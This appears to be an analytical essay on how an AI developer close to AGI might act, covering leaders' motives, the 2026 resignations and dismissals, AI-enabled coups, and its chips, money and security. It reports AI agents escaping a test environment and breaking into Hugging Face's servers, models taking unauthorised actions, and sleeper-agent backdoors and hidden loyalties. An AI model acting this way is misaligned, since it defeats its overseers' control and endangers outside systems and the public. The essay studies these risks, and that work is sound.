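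Private messages are better evidence of motives than essays, though few are public. In September 2017, OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, a fellow co-founder who wanted control of the company. They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could use AGI to create a dictatorship. For the same reason, they objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. They also asked Sam Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. The emails, released in a lawsuit, show that founders of a leading developer took seriously both the risk that someone worse would build AGI first and the risk that one person would gain too much power. However, the writers were negotiating at the time, and the emails do not show what anyone wants now.

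A leader who wants power is hard to tell from one who fears that someone worse will win, because both will keep the model among a few trusted people. One test is whether the leader accepts checks that also apply to them, such as a board that can dismiss the chief executive or an outside auditor who can see how senior staff use the model. A leader who only fears someone worse winning has less reason to object to these checks, unless they take a lot of time. Similarly, a patriotic developer would offer its government control of the model, while one that only fears a foreign rival might not, because it may distrust its own government nearly as much.

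Scientific ambition is the easiest motive to overlook, because researchers rarely give it as a reason to risk other people's lives. Bengio admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because it was too painful to think that his life's work could do harm. He assumed that the danger was remote and that others would fix it in time. A researcher a month from AGI would have a much stronger reason to think this way than he did.

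### Why the developer is not one agent

Founders generally want to keep control of the company and finish what they started. Investors want a return, and once a company's shares trade publicly, a falling price puts pressure on its leaders too. Safety staff want time to test the model and the authority to say no. The board has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it relies on the chief executive for most of what it knows. The state wants a security advantage and no surprises, and it can force a company to obey.

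OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed that the people with formal power may not be able to use it. The company's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

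The staff were able to restore the chief executive because nearly all of them acted together and had jobs available elsewhere. The directors who had worried about oversight lost. A company's employees, as a group, do not necessarily favor caution.

Legal structure offers some protection. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. That lets them turn down a profitable but dangerous plan. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they are less likely than others to object when the company puts profit first.

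As AGI gets close, urgency and secrecy reduce the number of people who decide. A developer that fears theft tells fewer employees about its best model, and safety researchers who do not know about a model cannot object to how the company uses it. Leaders who fear a rival may decide over a weekend what a committee would have discussed for a month. Directors can be the last to learn of a decision. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in 2022, has said the board learned of the release from Twitter. A board could know even less about a model that the company uses only internally, because no public release would alert it.

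Disagreement also affects who remains involved in the decisions. Those who object too often may lose access or resign, and the rest may take the resulting agreement as a sign that they are right.

### The resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026

Between early September and early October 2026, two employees resigned from leading developers with public warnings, and OpenAI dismissed three more.

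#### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early, most compute-heavy stage of model training, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In seven posts on X, Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, Coxon wrote, but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon thought that agreements between American developers were becoming more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

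This is an insider's testimony about motives, and Coxon does not allege any particular wrongdoing at Anthropic. *Scoop*, an interview for Axios (Mills, 2026), reports that Coxon had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Coxon expected that it might, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners, and described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any shares vested. The company was about to go public, so giving up shares that might have been worth a great deal is some evidence of sincerity. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI.

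By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026), Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which came with a similar warning, had reached about 6 million. The blogger attributes the difference to senior colleagues confirming what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said the company had no plan that was clearly on track. The 10% figure is a personal estimate, but people in such jobs rarely publish one.

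On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace. In a CNN interview the next day, Amodei mostly agreed with Coxon. The timing suggests that the resignation had some influence, but Amodei may have begun earlier, because four days is a short time to write a three-part plan for regulating an industry. Coxon raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei's version of pacing did not involve halting training. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as before, which gives no sign that the company had slowed down by then.

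#### David Robinson

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

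Robinson mainly criticizes OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. If Robinson is right, a developer with AGI cannot safely use the method that made it successful, because a single failure might be too large to learn from. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

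Robinson, who joined OpenAI in 2023, also claimed to be among its longest-serving employees. If that is right, few of the people who would handle AGI there were at the company when it made its early promises.

#### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

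OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details. The company had already cited the handling of sensitive information by the start of October, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

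The researchers give a different account. As Korbak understood it, the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement.

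An outsider cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it. Both accounts could be partly true. A developer close to AGI has good reason to guard its methods strictly, since it could lose its lead through a leak. But strict rules also make it easier to fire a critic for breaking one, and harder for anyone else to check whether that was the real reason. Whichever account is right, staff may become more careful when they talk to outside evaluators.

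#### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

In a letter on 8 October, Bengio asked safety-minded staff at the leading companies to resign, arguing that safety work there is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The letter quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who thought that things might well get out of control, but who had accepted the race and carried on working.

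Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all better access to information and resources. He is also using the letter to recruit. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and writes that groups like it need more people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

The strongest argument against leaving is that the most cautious people would go first, leaving decisions about AGI to those who worry least. The argument depends on whether cautious employees can change anything by staying. If they can delay a dangerous step or warn a regulator, losing them could do great harm. But if they mostly write reports that never change a decision, they may only be making the company look more careful than it is.

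#### How much leverage dissenters have

The cases suggest that a dissenter can get attention quickly but has little direct control over what the company does next. Coxon's posts reached a very large audience and the chief executive agreed with them, but there is no public evidence that they stopped a training run. Chan describes researchers whose letter reached the company's oversight bodies only after they had lost their jobs. Five people leaving cannot hold up companies of this size the way 700 people threatening to leave did in 2023.

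The response to Hubinger suggests that public agreement from colleagues who stay may be more powerful than another resignation. A company can call one former employee mistaken or bitter, but would find it awkward to say this about the person who runs its alignment research.

Staff also lose leverage as AI takes over more of the work, because a threat to leave matters less when the company can replace them. Once AI systems can do most of a researcher's job, the leaders can carry on without the researchers. Employees who want binding rules on the use of AGI should therefore try to get them well before the company has it.

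### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

Fear that someone worse would get there first has driven a large scientific project before. Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bombs joined the project because they thought Germany might build one first. In late 1944, after the Allies took Strasbourg, an American intelligence team found papers there showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

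The project continued after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July and destroyed Hiroshima with another on 6 August. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the surrender.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience once the German threat had faded. He left in December 1944, after agreeing to tell colleagues that he was worried about family in Poland. Decades later, he wrote that the most common reason others gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Others feared for their careers, and most were content to let somebody else decide how to use the bomb.

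In July 1945, Leo Szilard and dozens of other scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Officials held the petition back, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The Manhattan Project continued after its original reason, Germany, no longer applied. Germany had been the main reason for many of the scientists, but not for the officials in charge, who decided whether to continue. As early as May 1943, the committee overseeing the project had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. According to Rotblat, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner party in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

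A developer could behave in the same way. If its most feared rival gave up or turned out to be years behind, the leaders might point to another rival, or to the patients who would die while they waited. One case cannot establish a rule, though, and this one differs from a race to AGI in several ways:

- The United States was still at war with Japan, so its officials had an immediate use for the bomb. A developer might have no comparable emergency.
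- The project was secret and most of its workers did not know what they were making. AI researchers know what they are building, and they can resign in public.
- The bomb earned no money. A developer has customers and investors who want it to continue even if no rival is left.
- The builders of the bomb could finish it and still leave it unused. A misaligned AGI could be dangerous as soon as its developer runs it.
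- Captured papers settled the question about Germany. A developer will probably never have such clear proof about its rivals, so its first reason may never clearly lapse.

Public dissent makes stopping somewhat more likely than it was in 1945, but revenue and uncertainty about rivals make it less likely, and they probably matter more.

### How a few insiders could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses how a very small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to take over a country. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, discusses the argument in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). The report does not accuse any company leader of planning a coup.

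A coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse or raise the alarm. Most countries take this safeguard for granted, and replacing those people with AI removes it. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is about 98%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real plotters would choose loyal people and one refusal might encourage others.

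The report describes three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier.

**Obedient AI workers.** A leader replaces human staff with AI systems that follow their orders. The danger is greatest when a head of government or a general replaces officials or soldiers. In a company, a chief executive might replace the engineers and security staff who would otherwise notice misuse of the model.

**Hidden loyalties.** Someone at the developer could train the AI to behave normally but to serve one person when it matters. If an army then uses the AI to control its weapons, that person could turn the weapons on the government. An AI with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to the models it helps to build. Hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses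 when told it was 2024, and the usual safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

**Exclusive access** means that a few people can use an AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons. Internal deployment creates this situation automatically, at least for a while. If AI research is moving quickly, even a lead of a few months could mean a large gap in capability.

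#### Safeguards

The report recommends that developers set and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, and apply them to their own senior staff. They should audit models for hidden loyalties and protect them from tampering. They should give several independent groups access to the best systems, so that no group has capabilities nobody else can match. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

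A developer can record every request that its executives make of the model and have several people review the records. Proving that a model has no hidden loyalty is much harder, because the auditors may not know what would trigger it. Wider access could also make theft or misuse more likely, though a developer can let outsiders use a model without giving them the weights. Rules meant to constrain the chief executive offer little protection if the chief executive can change them alone.

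#### Would company leaders try it?

There are good reasons to doubt that the leaders of these companies would attempt a coup. They are already rich and influential, and would risk prison for gains they may not want. They would still need help from engineers who could expose them. The state has soldiers and police, and can cut the power to a data centre. Rivals may have AI that is almost as good. A plotter would also have to trust the AI with enormous power, which a misaligned AI could keep for itself. Nothing in the resignations and dismissals of 2026 suggests that anyone was planning a coup.

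These reasons are weaker against a gradual takeover than against a sudden one. A leader could limit access for security, replace staff to save money and take over government work under ordinary contracts, without deciding to seize power. The leader could also mean well. According to Coxon, many people at Anthropic believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to go first. In a crisis, someone who thinks this way could conclude that letting the government or the board take control would be irresponsible.

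The danger of a coup may also be greater in government than in companies, because a head of state already commands an army and needs only to make it obedient. A developer that handed its AGI to the state to prevent a corporate coup could make a coup by the head of state easier. Supervision by a legislature or a court would help reduce both dangers, but only if its members knew the model existed.

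## What the developer needs: computing power, money and security

A developer close to AGI needs chips, electricity, money, staff it can trust and protection from thieves. It can get more of some of these within days, but others take years, so its worst shortage depends on how much time it has left.

### Which needs are scarcest

The table ranks six needs by how much a shortage of each would hold the developer back, given what the developer could still do to relieve it. The ranking is a judgement, and it assumes a developer like Anthropic or OpenAI in late 2026, with plenty of cash and mostly rented chips.

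| Need | Rank in the last month | Rank in the last year | How quickly the developer can get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from theft | 1 | 2 | Days to cut access; years to stop state-backed thieves |
| Trusted staff | 2 | 4 | Days to move existing staff; months to hire, and longer to know whom to trust |
| Chips for experiments | 3 | 1 | Days to take them from customers; weeks or months to rent them, if anyone has some to spare |
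| Chips to run the AI | 4 | 5 | As above, and better software gets more work out of each chip |
| Electricity | 5 | 3 | Immediate with rented chips; years for a new supply |
| Cash | 6 | 6 | Weeks or months while investors are willing |

Cash comes last only because these developers already have so much of it. A smaller company would put it near the top.

In the last year before AGI, the developer needs chips for experiments most, because most research computing goes into finding out what works. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. An AI that writes code quickly makes the shortage of chips worse, because researchers then have more ideas ready to test.

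A company's own use of its AI can also rapidly increase its need for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. That pace cannot last, since usage would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but even a few more doublings would take many chips from other work. Better software partly offsets this need. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

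Electricity limits how many new chips a developer can switch on. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In the last month before AGI, the developer can only use sites that already have power.

Money can attract skilled people, but a new employee needs months to learn the company's systems, and the developer has to decide whether to trust someone it barely knows with its most valuable secret. In the final month it will rely on the people it already has. Many of them will be needed for two jobs at once, because the people who understand the model best are also best able to check its work.

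### Where to find chips in a hurry

The fastest way to get more chips is to rent ones that are already running. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But most of the rest was already in use for other work, so a developer has to find an owner who would rather rent out its chips than continue that work.

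Anthropic found one in SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic made deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing power through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one agreement disclosed in SpaceX's prospectus, which costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and can be canceled by either side.

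A developer that expects AGI should worry about that last term. If the chips' owner hears that AGI is weeks away, it may want them back, especially if it has its own AI project. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its plans from what it rents.

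Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases dedicated data centres to fill with equipment it controls. The leases run for five years and cost $125.2 billion before interest. This would make it harder for a rival to cut off Anthropic's computing power, but it would help a developer a month away from AGI only if the data centres were already running.

### A worked chip budget

Suppose a developer has an AI that can do a researcher's job and wants to know how many copies it can run. Anthropic is a good example because outsiders know roughly how large its fleet of AI chips is and how it divides its spending. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 the fleet could do as much calculation as 1.19 million Nvidia H100s.

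Over the next six months, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and by estimate less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

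The other figures in the example are assumptions. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word.

| Quantity | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 1,190,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch's estimate; 90% interval 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Share serving customers | One third | Rounded up from "less than a third" of spending; assumed to hold for chips too |
| Share used for final training runs | One sixth | Assumed |
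| Share used for experiments and other research | One half | What remains |
| Top speed of one H100 | 1,979 trillion calculations a second | Manufacturer's specification, at 8-bit precision |
| Part of that speed achieved when running the AI | 10% | Assumed |
| Calculations needed for each token | 1 trillion | Assumed, for a model that uses 500 billion of its weights at a time |
| Speed of one copy | 50 tokens a second | Assumed |

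At 10% of its top speed, one chip does about 198 trillion calculations each second, which is enough to produce 198 tokens. Each copy of the AI researcher needs 50 tokens a second, so one chip can run about four copies. The whole fleet could run about 4.7 million copies.

This estimate is very rough. Uncertainty about the fleet's size alone gives a range of 3.3 million to 6.8 million. A model that needed five times as many calculations per token would cut the central figure to about 940,000, while software that got 30% of the chips' top speed would raise it to about 14 million. The fleet has also grown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch, more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025.

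#### Taking a fifth of the customers' chips

Running 4.7 million copies would leave no chips for customers, training or experiments. The developer would more likely start by taking some chips from customers. In this example, customers use about 397,000 chips, so taking a fifth of them would free about 79,000.

Those chips could run about 314,000 more copies of the AI researcher or increase the number of chips for experiments by about 13%.

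The developer would lose some revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the half-year was $16.286 billion. If revenue fell in proportion to the chips serving customers (another assumption), the company would lose about $540 million a month. That is a small sum for a company with more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments. Moving a fifth of the whole fleet would take 60% of the customers' chips and reduce revenue by about $1.6 billion a month.

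Renting more chips would be cheaper. *Epoch AI's AI Chip Users Documentation (2026)* estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent in 2024. At that price, 79,000 more would cost about $113 million a month, roughly a fifth of the $540 million in revenue the company would lose by taking them from customers. A developer should therefore rent chips first if it can find them. If it can't, it may decide that a month of faster research is worth the lost revenue.

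The real loss could be smaller than the example suggests if the developer started with free users, who bring in little money. It could also be larger, because a business that cannot rely on the service may move its work to a competitor for good. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

#### Why experiments may hold back the copies

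The extra copies would need chips to test their ideas. If 314,000 AI researchers shared the 595,000 chips set aside for research, each would have about two, whereas 2,000 human researchers (an assumed number) would have about 300 each.

Most of the copies would therefore spend much of their time waiting, or doing work that needs few experiments, such as checking code or analysing old results. The developer might do better to run fewer copies and give each one more computing power for experiments. The example doesn't show how much either choice would speed up research, but it does show why experiments rank above running the AI in both columns of the first table.

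### How much money is enough

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Tully (2026) puts the figure at $122 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The company's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the half-year, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

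Anthropic's future bills are much larger. Tully finds that it cannot cancel $441 billion, or about 70%, of the $630 billion in seven contracts with computing suppliers. It has to pay that even if it leaves the chips idle, while its customers have no such obligation. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments could put great pressure on its margins if demand slows.

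These needs have also grown faster than Anthropic expected. Futurum Group cites internal projections, shared with potential investors before the prospectus, of about $80 billion in cloud costs through 2029. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend that much in two years.

#### The November share offering

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Tully wrote that the company was likely to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Parekh wrote that by 28 October some investors were talking about a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion.

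Investors were becoming less sure about AI spending in general and were comparing what companies spent on AI infrastructure with what they earned from it. The share prices of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing power, had each fallen more than 30% in October, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes.

The offering still went ahead in November, so a leading developer could sell shares to the public even while other AI shares were falling. But the developer could not have known the price a month ahead. Some investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's value by hundreds of billions of dollars before the sale began. A developer that needed the money in a particular week might have had to accept a much lower price.

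If Anthropic raised the full $100 billion, lost all its revenue, and kept quadrupling its computing bill every year from the third quarter's annual rate of $40 billion, the new money and its June reserves would last about a year and a half. This estimate is generous in one respect, because existing shareholders could also sell in the offering and would keep the proceeds from their shares. A developer in this position could reach AGI without new money only if it had no more than a year to go.

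#### Who carries the risk

A developer can pay for a data centre over several years. For some of Anthropic's sites, banks, insurers and other large investors lend the money, Anthropic promises years of payments, and suppliers such as Broadcom and Google take on part of the risk. Epoch AI therefore thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' computing power. Forlini puts the potential financing at $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

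The arrangement works as long as lenders trust the suppliers and the suppliers expect the developer to keep growing. A long fall in AI share prices could weaken that trust and that expectation, and the developer's next data centre might then be late because a supplier could not borrow. Falling share prices also make it harder to keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

New shareholders have limited power to make Anthropic go faster. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. Nobody could easily outvote the founders if they wanted to stop selling a model for safety reasons, but the company would still have to pay for its chips, and investors could refuse to buy more shares or lend it more money.

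### Raising money while keeping a secret

Investors want to see growing sales, impressive products and reasons to expect more of both. A developer that has just built AGI may want to hide it from rivals, thieves and governments. If so, it can't show the model to investors, even though seeing it could persuade them to pay for almost anything.

Companies have already given away useful information while raising money. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI sent its investors a memo in April 2026 arguing that Anthropic was short of computing power. OpenAI gave its own capacity for 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. Epoch later used the Anthropic figure as the main basis for its estimate of Anthropic's fleet, while noting that a competitor's estimate might be wrong. The chip budget above therefore depends partly on a document that OpenAI wrote to win over investors.

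Anthropic revealed more in its prospectus, including the names of its computing partners and how much it had promised to pay each. A rival can use such figures to estimate how many chips Anthropic will have and when. It can also compare the cost of serving customers with the total bill to see how much is left for research.

Selling shares to the public makes secrecy even harder. A company can often keep a discovery quiet between its regular reports, but it has much less freedom to do so while selling new shares, because buyers could sue if it left out something that important. In the United States, it also generally can't give major news to a few favoured investors unless they agree to keep it confidential. Employees who traded shares based on what they knew about the model would be breaking the law.

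A developer has several ways to reduce the conflict:

- It can raise the money early, before it has anything to hide. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, before its public offering.
- It can borrow from a few suppliers or large investors who sign confidentiality agreements. This is quicker and quieter, but those suppliers may be rivals.
- It can keep selling an older model and let investors judge the company by that. This works until the older model falls behind and sales slow down.
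- It can describe its plans without giving results. Investors may accept this from a company with a good record, but rivals can read the same plans.

Raising the money early is the safest of these, but a developer that has raised a lot by promising fast growth will find it harder to tell its investors that it wants to slow down.

### What thieves would want

A developer's two most valuable secrets are its weights and its research insights, meaning what its staff have learned about building better models.

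Stealing the weights saves a thief the cost of developing the model. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, according to Epoch AI. The theft is most useful to a rival company or a government that already has the chips to run the model.

Research insights can be worth even more. Epoch points out that frontier developers spend heavily on experiments because they don't know which of many possible directions will work, while a company further behind can learn from them and skip much of this. A thief who learns which ideas worked can therefore save most of the cost of research, and can use those ideas to build the next model as well as copy the current one.

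Model weights and research insights also need different protection. The weights of a large model fill many terabytes, so a developer can limit how much data leaves its systems and watch for large transfers. A research insight may fit on one page or in an employee's memory. The developer can protect it only by limiting who learns it, which means fewer people can use it.

#### RAND's five levels

The American research organisation RAND (2024) set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each is defined by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop. The last column gives only a general idea of what each level involves.

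| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Roughly what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic measures such as software updates and access rules |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | A full security programme of the kind that good technology companies have |
| 3 | Organised crime groups and insiders | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, close monitoring and outside testing |
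| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading states' hacking agencies | Isolated systems, strong physical protection and careful vetting of staff |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Near-total isolation, trusted hardware and suppliers, and probably help from a government |

A company can reach the lower levels mostly with products and methods that other companies already use. The upper levels take years because they may need specially designed buildings and hardware. Karnofsky's estimate of more than two years for protection against state-backed thieves is for these upper levels.

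AGI would probably be the world's most valuable software, and it would be an obvious target for a high-priority operation by a state. A developer that succeeds next month will probably have a security system designed to stop less determined thieves.

#### The problem of rented chips

Cloud companies own almost all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The cloud companies' employees can physically reach the machines, and some of these companies are building competing AI. The developer can write rules into its contracts and encrypt its weights, but it does not control the data centers where the chips are kept.

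The quickest way to get chips is also a security risk. Every new site that runs the model is another place from which someone might copy it, and a deal signed in a hurry leaves less time to inspect the site. A careful developer could keep its newest model at a few well-protected sites and use the others for experiments or older models, but it would then have fewer places to run its AI researchers.

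### What security costs in research speed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their AI systems took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks, while OpenAI's lasted two, according to Nolan (2026). Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave safeguard and security work to researchers who normally train models, and stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The teams had to meet set security goals before returning to their usual work.

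The companies were mainly worried about what their own models might do, but many of the measures that guard against this also protect against thieves, because a system that can contain a model is usually harder for outsiders to break into.

The main loss from a pause like this is time rather than money. If "several weeks" means three, and training uses a sixth of the fleet, as in the chip budget, the idle chips would have cost about $380 million at the third quarter's rate of spending. They would have cost less if the company used them for something else. A company whose models are improving twice as fast as before would also lose as much progress in those three weeks as it used to make in six.

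Permanent security restrictions can delay research more than a pause does. If separate networks, approvals and limits on sharing results slowed research by 10% (an assumed figure), the developer would lose more than a month of progress over a year, which is over half of a two-month lead. The restrictions could still be worthwhile, since a theft could eliminate the whole lead at once.

In November, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had deliberately delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The delay affected pre-training, the early stage that uses the most computing power. The spokesperson added that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

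This is some evidence that a leading developer will accept a delay for security before a model exists, which is the best time to do it. It is weak evidence of what the company would do near AGI. The spokesperson was answering reports that employees feared executives would put profits first, and Mills doesn't name the model or say how long the delay was. The length matters because a company can easily accept a week's delay, while accepting three months with a rival close behind would be much stronger evidence of its priorities.

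### How shortages look from outside

A chip shortage may affect customers first, as the developer lowers usage limits, makes new customers wait or withdraws the features that use the most computing power. It may also raise prices, which frees chips and loses less revenue than cutting everyone's access equally.

Neither is strong evidence of AGI by itself, because the whole industry has been short of chips. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that despite record spending, companies were not buying enough computing power to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A popular product is enough to explain rationing in such a market.

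Rationing is more revealing when the developer's fleet is also growing quickly, since the new chips must be going somewhere else. A listed company has to publish figures that help outsiders check this. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 45%, to $16.8 billion, while its computing bill rose by more than 70%, from $5.6 billion to nearly $10 billion. Anthropic could have been shifting computing power towards research, or paying for new capacity before customers needed it. Mowshowitz offers a simpler explanation for the slower sales growth: competitors' models had become more attractive.

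Sudden chip deals are another sign, especially when a developer rents from a rival or pays a lot for an early start. Parekh, in *AI*, described Anthropic's first SpaceX agreement as a deal "of sudden convenience", made when a shortage of computing power was holding back the company's growth. Anthropic had an ordinary reason to hurry, because customers wanted more than it could supply. A similar deal would be harder to explain if the developer were turning customers away and had no new product to launch.

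Restrictions on staff are harder for outsiders to see, but strong sales are a less likely explanation for them. The developer might move a team to a closed building, ban personal phones, stop researchers from attending conferences or make them ask permission to travel. It might also advertise for security guards and specialists in insider threats. Epoch archives job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI daily, so outsiders could spot a sudden change in whom they hire. Developers will still publish few details of their security, since these could help an attacker. Anthropic's first risk report under the current version of its policy devotes about two of its more than one hundred pages to the security of its weights.

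New restrictions can also follow an ordinary leak or a badly behaved model, as they did in the summer of 2026. These signs matter most when several appear within a few weeks and the company gives no good reason for them. A developer that cuts off paying customers, rents every chip it can find and stops its researchers from travelling has probably found a more valuable use for its chips than serving customers.

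## The first use: putting the AI to work on AI research

That more valuable use would probably be AI research. Most people who have described the arrival of AGI in detail expect the developer to use its new model to build a better one before trying to cure a disease or selling the model to a bank. Leading companies already use their models this way, and two have published figures on how much they do so.

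People disagree about what happens next. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress could run away within a year. But a shortage of chips could slow it down, as could research problems that get harder faster than the AI gets better.

### Why research comes first

A developer has few people who can do AI research at the highest level and can't hire many more in its last month, but it can start more copies of a model within days if it has the chips. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. It considers a company that goes from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Such a company might soon be able to gain far more from that labour than from selling access to its models.

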